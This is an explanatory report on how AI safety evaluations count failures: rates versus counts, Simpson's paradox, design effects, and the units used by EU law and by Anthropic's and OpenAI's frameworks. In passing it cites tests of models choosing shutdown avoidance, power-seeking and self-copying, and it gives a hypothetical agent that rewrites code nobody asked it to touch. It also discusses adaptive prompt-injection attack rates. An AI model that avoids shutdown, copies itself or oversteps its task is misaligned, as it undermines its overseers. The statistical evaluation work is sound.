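In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 sets of background instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. On questions where no instructions in the small test had raised the probability of a bad choice above 50%, the error was 14 points. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, and the simpler method did only slightly worse on them, with an error of 18 points.

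These experiments extend at most a thousandfold beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to 10 million is a ten-thousandfold extension. Their test and deployment requests also came from the same source, but real attackers change their requests in response to what the model refuses. Schaeffer and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with repeated attempts at one request, where the forecast also depends on the rare cases that a small test measures worst. A developer can reasonably investigate or delay a release because of such a forecast, but the forecast is much weaker as evidence that a release is safe.

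### Whether counts or rates should decide

Once a product is in use, people can count harms instead of forecasting them. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Booth took this as a sign that the technology's potential for harm had become clearer.

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of reported harms can't be interpreted without the number of opportunities for harm. If the count doubles, AI systems may be failing at a higher rate, but people may also be using them twice as much or reporting more of the failures.

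Good evidence supports the objection about reporting. The figures Booth used come from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database probably misses many incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used the database to judge which phase self-driving car incidents were in, such as growth or decline, and compared the results with those from California's mandatory reports. Agreement between the two sources was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

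Even the number of incidents depends on whether one counts database entries or the instances of harm they describe. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same database for US cases of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm. Matching entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The instances of harm described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters on several platforms.

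Estimates based on usage figures put the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly grew by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of conversations with a bad response fell by nearly half, from 60% to 33%.

The estimates are rough. The totals are probably too high because Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests, which deliberately use conversations that models are likely to fail on. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to both years and to other companies' chatbots, so the tripling reflects only growth in users. They also counted each affected user as one conversation per week. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the estimates of harm and 1.5 in those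 of use, the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen was only 59%.

Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, made the usual objection to rates in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, saying that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users can be quite a few people, even though the percentage sounds small. The choice of denominator can also make a product look safer than it is. For AI in hospitals, Santoro suggests three candidates: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. If 10 patients come to harm in a year with 100,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 encounters, the rates are 0.01%, 0.2% and 1%. A hospital could halve the first rate by running the model twice as often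 in the background, even if the same number of patients came to harm.

Rates are the right basis for choosing between two versions of a product when the choice doesn't affect how much people use it. Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one in 10,000 conversations, or 100 of the million conversations people have with it. An update halves the rate, but use quadruples, so the number of harmful conversations rises to 200. If use would have quadrupled anyway, the old version would have caused 400, and withdrawing the update would be a mistake. If the update attracted the new users, the extra 100 harmful conversations are a result of releasing it, and the right choice is less clear. It depends partly on what those users would have done otherwise. Some might have had no help at all, and others might have called a helpline.

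Companies need counts to make decisions about resources. A company that must refer people to crisis services has to plan for 1.2 million people a week, whatever percentage of its users they are. The count also shows how much harm an improvement could prevent. Halving a rate of 0.01% prevents 50 harmful conversations in a product with a million conversations and 50,000 in one with a billion, so the larger product justifies far more work on the same fault. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot for a year needs to know the chance of harm over that year for someone who uses it similarly, rather than the total or the rate per message.

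If a harm is so severe that even one case is unacceptable, the acceptable rate per episode must fall as use grows. Keeping the chance of at least one such event in 10 million episodes below 1% requires a rate below about one in a billion per episode. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion episodes without the harm. A developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the system cannot access the tools needed to cause the harm.

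## Pooled comparisons and the number of independent observations

A failure rate from deployment averages over all the work a system received, and two systems rarely receive the same mix. If one gets harder work, it can have the higher pooled failure rate even if it fails less often than the other on work of the same difficulty. This can happen even when the unit, the scoring and the period are the same for both.

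### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Suppose a company gives 1,000 tasks to each of two agents, A and B, and counts the tasks they fail:

| Tasks | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | A |
| Long | 160 of 800 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | A |
| All | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | B |

Agent A fails less often than agent B on both short and long tasks, but more than twice as often overall. This happens because both agents fail far more often on long tasks, which make up 80% of A's work but only 20% of B's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after the author of a 1951 paper on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid data, in which a larger share of cases were fatal in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group.

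This can't happen when both agents get the same mix. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the failure rates of A and B on tasks of type i, and let wᵢ be that type's share of the tasks, which is the same for both. Then

B's overall rate − A's overall rate = Σ wᵢbᵢ − Σ wᵢaᵢ = Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)

If A is safer on every type, every bᵢ − aᵢ is positive, so the weighted sum is positive too and A is safer overall.

Simpson's paradox can't occur in the failure rates of two models that both answer every item of the same benchmark. It can occur when the models are scored on different sets of items, as happens in deployment logs, when technical faults end some runs early, or when each agent's score covers only the tasks it qualified for.

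The proof applies to rates, but pooling can distort odds ratios even when both agents face the same mix of tasks. Suppose A fails 10% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, while B fails 50% and 90%. B's odds of failure are nine times A's on each type. If half of each agent's tasks are short and half are long, A fails 30% overall and B fails 70%, so the pooled odds ratio is only 5.4. The agents are still in the right order, but the pooled ratio is smaller than the ratio for either type of task.

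An average can also hide opposite results, even with equal weights. If A fails 1% of short tasks and 23% of long ones, and B fails 3% and 21%, both fail 12% of an even mix. This happened with the scaffold that made one model more sycophantic and another less so, with almost no change on average. Opposite results are common in tests of ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that 29.5% of pairs of models rank one way on science questions and the other way on art and sports questions. For those pairs, the share of questions from each subject can determine which model scores higher overall.

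*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating the questions by context showed that bias had worsened significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, though it is closer to the opposite effects hidden by pooling, described above, than to a reversal in every group. If the model answered the same questions before and after training, the equal-weights proof rules out a full reversal.

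### What caused the mix

The company can't choose between A and B from the table alone, because the right choice depends on why A had more long tasks.

If managers sent the long tasks to A because they trusted it more, the company should compare the agents separately on each type of task. It can still get a fair overall figure by applying each agent's failure rates to the same mix of tasks. If half the tasks were short and half long, A would fail 10.5% and B 13.5%, so A is the better choice.

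Now suppose managers assign requests at random, and the agents determine how long the work becomes. A tends to turn a simple request into a large project by rewriting code that nobody asked it to touch. The table could be the same, but the long tasks would now be a result of using A. Switching to B would cut the failure rate from 16.2% to 6.6%, so B is the better choice. Comparing long tasks only with other long tasks would leave out the main way A causes failures.

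The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second situation with a birth control pill that promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A researcher who wants the pill's overall effect should not separate women by whether they became pregnant, because preventing pregnancy is one of the ways the pill affects clotting. Both situations can generate identical data, so no statistical test can distinguish them, and researchers have to find out how the tasks or patients came to be in their groups.

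Judea Pearl proved a causal version of the equal-weights result. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group also makes it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the sizes of the groups. Managers' preferences don't violate this condition, but an agent violates it by lengthening its own tasks.

Both causes can operate at once if managers send A the harder requests and A then makes them even longer. In that case, neither the pooled rates nor the rates by final length measure the effect of choosing A. The company could instead group requests by something fixed before the agent starts, such as a manager's estimate of how long a person would need. This works as long as the estimate captures the difficulty that influenced the managers' choice of agent.

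Random assignment makes a lopsided mix of tasks unlikely in a large test but not in a small one. If two agents get 20 tasks each, one may get most of the long ones by chance. Dong, Cai and Zhao, replying to Pearl, argue that Simpson's paradox can arise in several ways without a common cause, including through accidental associations. So it is worth checking the mix even after random assignment, or giving both agents the same tasks.

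The cause doesn't matter for some decisions. A team that repairs A's failures should plan for 162 per thousand tasks as long as A keeps getting the same work.

### Correlations across models and within one model

Group-level data can also mislead researchers about individuals. The classic example is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. But states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The correlation was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across nine larger regions. The likely reason is that immigrants mostly settled in states where the rest of the population was more literate.

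Inferring the behaviour of individuals from a correlation between groups later became known as the ecological fallacy. State totals aren't enough to tell whether the people with one trait also have the other. If 10% of a state's people are foreign-born and 10% are illiterate, these could be the same people or two groups with nobody in common.

In AI evaluation, the groups are often models and the members are their answers. Suppose researchers compare 30 models and find that those with longer written reasoning give fewer harmful answers. The models that reason longer may be newer and better trained, and within each model, the answers with the longest reasoning may be the most harmful. The researchers therefore can't conclude from this comparison that making a model reason for longer would make it safer.

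Robinson derived an equation that connects the levels. Rearranged and applied to models, it is

r = hₓ × h_y × r(across) + √(1 − hₓ²) × √(1 − h_y²) × r(within)

Here r is the correlation over all answers from all models, r(across) is the correlation between the models' averages, and r(within) is the typical correlation inside one model. The squares of hₓ and h_y are the shares of each quantity's variance that lie between models. Suppose 64% of the variance in reasoning length is between models, but only 4% of the variance in harmfulness, so hₓ is 0.8 and h_y is 0.2. If the correlation is −0.9 across models and +0.3 within them, the correlation over all answers is −0.144 + 0.176, or about 0.03. The relationship is therefore strongly negative, moderately positive or almost absent, depending on the unit of analysis.

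Researchers have to vary the length of a model's reasoning to find out how longer reasoning affects that model. A correlation between long reasoning and harmful answers in its ordinary output isn't enough, because a difficult request may cause both.

Agreement between AI judges can depend on the unit of analysis. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families scored answers from 32 models. Their agreement was about 0.99 when the unit was the model, but 0.72 when it was the individual answer, because averaging over many answers cancels out much of their disagreement. Someone could reasonably use these judges to rank the models, but it would be an ecological fallacy to infer that they agree almost perfectly about single answers. The error would matter most to a developer who uses a judge's scores as training rewards, because each reward depends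 on one answer.

Results for individuals aren't always the better evidence, though. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief among epidemiologists that they are. A buyer choosing one of the 30 models wants to know which models give fewer harmful answers, so the correlation across models is the useful one.

### Repeated runs are not new items

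Researchers who have chosen the right rate still need to know how precise it is. The usual measure is the standard error, or how much the rate would typically vary if they repeated the test with newly drawn items. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

Suppose testers run 200 items ten times each and see failures in 3.5% of the 2,000 runs. Ten runs of an item that the system always passes provide little more information than one, so treating all 2,000 as independent overstates the evidence. Leslie Kish's design effect, introduced for surveys in 1965, measures by how much. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. For groups of equal size it is

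design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of observations in each group, here the ten runs of one item, and ρ is the correlation between them. More exactly, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between items. It is 0 if every item has the same failure rate and 1 if each item gives the same result every time.

With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 2,000 runs are equivalent to 2,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 364, independent observations. The standard error is √5.5, or about 2.3, times as large as it would be if the runs were independent.

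Accounting for the design effect can change a release decision. Suppose the company will release the system only if the whole 95% interval is below 5%. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval from 2.7% to 4.3%, so the system passes. With the design effect, the interval widens to between 1.6% and 5.4%, so the system fails.

Running the same items more times soon adds little information. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same item, 200 items run once provide 200 independent observations. Running each item twice provides the equivalent of 267, ten times 364, and a hundred times 396. The limit is 200 ÷ 0.5, or 400. Ten runs of each item take 2,000 runs in total, and the same number spread over 1,000 items, two runs each, would provide the equivalent of 1,333 independent observations.

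This assumes that the claim extends beyond the 200 items, as it does when testers want to predict behaviour on similar requests. If the claim concerns only those 200 items, the variation between them adds no uncertainty, and repeated runs can make the result as precise as needed. The interval in the example would then be about 2.9% to 4.1%, narrower than the simple interval. Estimating success at k attempts also requires repeated runs.

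Real correlations can be much higher than 0.5. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times, for a total of 6,750 runs. The model settings left almost no randomness, so the runs of a scenario nearly always agreed. Counting them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so the analysis uses the scenario as its unit.

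The problem also affects repeated judgements by one AI judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among ten ratings of the same item by the same model. Those ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking the same judge again is therefore a poor substitute for asking a different judge or a person.

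### Clustered standard errors

Different items can also be related, as when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that evaluators handle this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. It starts with the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for related questions:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

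Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

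Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks each maths question in ten languages. The last column below divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
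| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much independent evidence.

Miller recommends averaging repeated runs of each question, then treating the question as the unit of analysis. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each question. The same questions are usually hard for both models, so the differences vary less than the scores do, which makes the comparison more precise without more data.

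Miller also suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. This figure comes from an example that calculates how many questions testers need for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. Miller gets 969, but this contains an arithmetic error, and the stated assumptions give about 730. Those assumptions include knowing each model's exact chance of success on every question. If each model instead answers each question once and either passes or fails, the same formula requires about 3,600 questions. Many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks at most, so small score gaps on them are weak evidence of a real difference between models.

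Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are therefore unreliable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. When questions were grouped, both the simple and the clustered intervals were too narrow in small tests.

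When a small test finds no failures, the method wrongly implies certainty that the failure rate is zero. After 20 runs without a failure, the bell-curve interval is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, is 0% to about 16%.

For grouped questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that lets the success rate vary between groups. It was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, though the comparison favoured it somewhat because they generated the data from the same kind of model. When they changed the assumptions behind the data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those based on a bell curve. Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, so the two papers' recommendations differ less for large benchmarks than for the small, expensive ones that now matter most.

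### When there are too few groups

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens when a fixed number of problems comes from progressively fewer sources. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, scored one small maths model on them and recorded how much the score varied between draws. The table also shows how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the score for the full pool of problems. One treats problems as independent, and the other estimates how much the score varies by resampling whole templates from the results.

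| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of score | Independent interval | Template interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the interval calculated without accounting for templates contains the true value about half the time. The template interval is much better but still too narrow, since ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ in general. Qiu found a more extreme failure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When 40 tasks came from two projects, the equivalent interval contained the true value 53% of the time, and when they came from a single project, it never did.

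Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widening the simple interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98%. It worked less well for success at 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. The standard correction may also fall short for safety tests that report attack success at k.

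The correction also can't show why scores vary. Qiu applied the formula to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a group. The formula predicted that drawing whole groups would make scores 3.1 times as variable, close to the 2.9 that Qiu measured. But the extra variation disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. Testers should therefore fix the mix before estimating how much correlation remains. Fixing the mix also protects them against Simpson's paradox.

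Even with a moderate number of groups, the method used to calculate an interval can determine whether a result counts as a finding. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in the memory that an agent writes for itself, using 36 facts with ten runs each. The correlation between runs on the same fact was only 0.077, which gives a design effect of 1.69. In one comparison between groups of runs, the interval based on the design effect included zero, but the one based on resampling whole facts did not. Resampling is the paper's preferred method because it reflects the statistic being calculated. This is reasonable with 36 facts, but the paper also estimates that a reliable answer would need about 141, so the effect is better treated as unsettled.

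Evaluators no longer have to implement these methods themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for clustered and paired comparisons, and all of the statistical methods in the library are decades old.

Grouping matters a great deal when a safety test finds no failures. By the rule of three, 520 prompts without a harmful answer put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.6%. But Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that authors often write such prompts as variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of just 0.1 between responses to the same template, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 2%. Kaur regards this calculation as a rough guide and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies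 between templates.

Prompts depend on each other even more when an attacker adapts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Suppose five experts each run such a campaign and none succeeds. The upper limit on the success rate would be 0.6% per prompt if the 500 prompts were treated as independent, but it is 45% per campaign if each campaign counts as one trial.

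## Which units laws, safety frameworks and model reports use

Laws and safety frameworks could settle choices such as whether to count prompts or whole campaigns before anyone runs a test. They would have to answer five questions:

- Is the object of the test a model or a system?
- How many attempts does the tester or attacker get?
- Does the grader score single steps or whole episodes?
- Which uses does the rate describe?
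- What rule turns the results into a verdict?

The EU's rules and Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks deal mostly with the object being assessed and the verdict. They let whoever runs the test choose the number of attempts.

### Models and systems in EU law

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into other products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, and the European Commission gives a user interface as an example. A model with only a chat window added can therefore be a system in law, even though an evaluator might say it has no scaffold.

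An agent usually falls under both sets of rules, because it is a system that typically contains a general-purpose model. Under *Recital 114* of the EU AI Act, the most powerful models keep their own obligations when a developer embeds them in a product. The boundary between models and systems is still disputed, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes new definitions because the older ones fit large language models poorly.

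Suppose a company builds a tool for screening job applications on another company's model. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the model's developer to evaluate the model and test it against attacks if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. *Article 9* requires the company selling the screening tool to test the tool if it counts as high-risk, even if the model itself got good results.

Article 9 requires testers to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. This stops them from picking a convenient metric after seeing the results, but the article doesn't specify which metric to use. It also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently", which could mean a good average or the right answer every time. Suppose the screening tool judges applications correctly in 95% of attempts and the threshold is 90%. It passes if the metric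 is average accuracy. If the metric is the share of applications it judges correctly five times out of five, and its errors are independent, it scores 77% and fails.

Companies have some time to decide how to interpret these obligations. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include employment.

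The unit can change within a single obligation. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model developers to report serious incidents, but Article 3 defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system. Developers therefore have to find out about failures in products that other companies built.

### What the Code of Practice leaves open

Developers can meet their Article 55 obligations by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose rules on evaluation are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations in August 2026, a year after they took effect (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

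The chapter applies to models, not systems, but it defines "model" broadly enough that versions with different tools or safeguards count as the same model. In a risk assessment, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. In a comparison between models, it means a single version.

The Code's definition can change the conclusion of a risk assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that tested only Fable might find that it refused dangerous biology requests and conclude that the risk was low. Under the Code's definition, the assessment also has to cover Mythos.

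The Code does not specify the number of attempts or whether to score steps or episodes. Developers must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", meaning the risk that a weak test hides what a model can do. They must at least match the abilities of likely misusers, and the scaffolds and tools of expected products. The Code suggests methods such as adapting computing power and rate limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with this part of the Code, records success at five attempts as one example of what developers report.

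The unspecified number of attempts matters when a developer wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one, which exempts the new model from independent external evaluation. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Suppose the approved model often solves a few hacking problems but never the rest, while the new model occasionally solves each of them. The new model could score lower with one attempt per problem and meet the condition, but score higher with 100 attempts and fail it.

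A regulator could argue that the second reading is correct wherever a misuser can retry, since the developer has to match the misuser's abilities. The Code also has the more general condition that the developer has no reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher, but a developer that ran only one attempt might never discover such grounds.

Developers define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to what a model can do. They then allow a safety margin for problems such as weak tests and safeguards that attackers bypass. The risk estimate used to reach the verdict may be a word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities, and the Code doesn't specify what period the probability covers. A 1% risk of a major cyberattack could therefore refer to one year or to the whole time the model is on the market.

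Developers must also give the EU's AI Office all relevant results, an account of how they scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to recalculate a rate in another unit. If 1% of episodes fail, there is a 95% chance that five random episodes include no failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need the outcome of every attempt to convert a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario.

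### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets its thresholds for "AI systems". Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

The unit for this kind of research ability has grown over time. An early version of the policy tested AI on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. A version from March 2025 had one threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The July 2026 version counts the whole research staff. As with the "all tasks" rule for occupations, AI could take over most of the work without reaching the threshold, because a few tasks might still need people.

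Anthropic therefore specified that the threshold is also reached if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI's own research is plausibly the cause. The February 2026 wording could have meant a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities or of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall capabilities.

The two readings can lead to different conclusions about whether the threshold is met. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and so doubles only the pace of improvement in algorithms, algorithms become 9 times as efficient while computing power still triples, for a combined improvement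 of 27 times. That is a year and a half of normal progress, so the threshold is met under the productivity reading but not under the one Anthropic chose.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how people use AI, so its unit is closer to a deployment than to a model. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. The same model could reach this threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence the training of its successors, but not on a shop's help desk.

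OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in "many well-protected systems", without a person guiding each step. The unit here is a model with strong tools, and the description covers the whole process of finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it.

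The word "can" leaves the number of attempts open. Suppose a model attacks 20 well-protected test systems and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. It would break into about two systems with one attempt at each, and about 13 with ten independent attempts at each. Probably only the second result would count as "many". The ambiguity made no visible difference for Astra, which OpenAI judged to be over the threshold, but it could change the verdict on a weaker model.

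The burden of proof affects the conclusion as much as the unit does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, four weeks before the release, the company concluded from its evaluations and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities. Suppose a model fails to break into any of 20 test systems. If the developer must show that the model is dangerous, it has no evidence for that, but if it must rule the danger out, 20 failures are not enough because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

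Anthropic had the same difficulty in February 2026 when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research. It decided that the model had not, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, so a wrong decision would have done less damage.

This table applies the five questions to the main rules and thresholds:

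| Rule or threshold | Object | Attempts | Scoring | Uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | System | Open | Open | Intended purpose | Thresholds set before testing |
| Code of Practice | All relevant versions of a model | Open, but must match likely misusers | Open | Expected uses and likely misuse | Developer's own risk tiers, with a safety margin |
| Anthropic, AI research | Anthropic's models | Open | All the work of its researchers, or overall AI progress | AI research | Full replacement, or a doubled rate of progress |
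| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Model with tools and access | Open | Finding and exploiting flaws without step-by-step guidance | Many well-protected systems | Evaluations and expert assessment |

### Units in the system cards

System cards come closer to answering the question about attempts, because they report actual tests. Anthropic's September card, for example, gives prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts. But people may leave out the unit when they repeat a figure.

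Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, lists "adaptive-attack success" of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. It takes the figures from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026). The 0.41% could mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

If the test had 40 scenarios, like the coding test in the September card, the second reading is impossible, because one scenario would be 2.5% of the total. The 0.41% would then be about 33 successes in 8,000 attempts. Those successes could all come from one scenario or be spread over 33, so the share of scenarios with a success could be anywhere from 2.5% to 82.5%. A company that took 0.41% as its risk from a persistent attacker could underestimate that risk by a factor of up to about 200.

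It can also be unclear which uses a rate covers. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and explaining which alignment tests it built after training the model. A customer who had assumed that a result with no observed failures covered all uses would have to limit that conclusion to the settings tested. Without a description of those settings, the customer can't tell whether the result applies to its own product.

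### Whether to fix the unit in advance

Scaffolds and attack budgets change quickly, so there is good reason not to write a fixed number into law. A rule that required testing with ten attempts would soon be too lenient if attackers could automate a thousand. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

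The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months and a safety buffer for sixfold scaling. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving them, and that it couldn't make confident predictions about the buffer with its methods. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better. A fixed rule can therefore force a developer to choose between following the policy and running a better test.

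But the same review found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n, though Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability. A required minimum number of attempts would have exposed the omission before the tests.

Fixing the unit also makes results comparable. If one laboratory reports success at one attempt and another reports success at a hundred, a regulator can't tell which model is safer. A fixed unit also stops developers from choosing the unit after seeing the results. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent measures by luck. A developer that can choose which measure to report then has a 27% chance of having at least one pass to report. Measures taken from the same runs usually agree more than independent ones would, so the real increase would be smaller.

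A regulator could get most of both benefits by requiring developers to record their answers to the five questions before each test, without dictating every answer. It could also set a short list of standard numbers of attempts, such as one, ten and a hundred, and revise it every year. When the list or a standard scaffold changes, testing at least one model under both the old and new versions would show how much of a change in scores comes from the method.

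### A reporting statement

The following statement, for an invented coding agent, answers all five questions:

> The company tested version 2.1 of its coding agent, which consists of a model, the company's standard scaffold and a filter on what tools return. An automated attacker made ten attempts at each of 400 scenarios, continuing after any success. Each attempt was one complete episode, which counted as a failure if the agent leaked private data or deleted files without permission at any step, even if it later repaired the damage. The company drew the scenarios at random from assignments in which customers let the agent read outside code, with one scenario per customer. The results do not cover web browsing. Before the test, the company decided to release the agent only if the whole 95% interval for the share of scenarios with at least one failure was below 5%. Eight scenarios (2.0%)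 had at least one failure, with an interval from 1.0% to 3.9%, so the agent passed. Of the 4,000 attempts, 24 (0.6%) caused a failure.

A customer with a 1% limit can see that the agent meets it per attempt but not per scenario. If the customer's system blocks an attacker after one attempt, the per-attempt rate of 0.6% is the relevant figure. If attackers could make a hundred attempts, neither figure is enough, and the customer should ask for a longer test.
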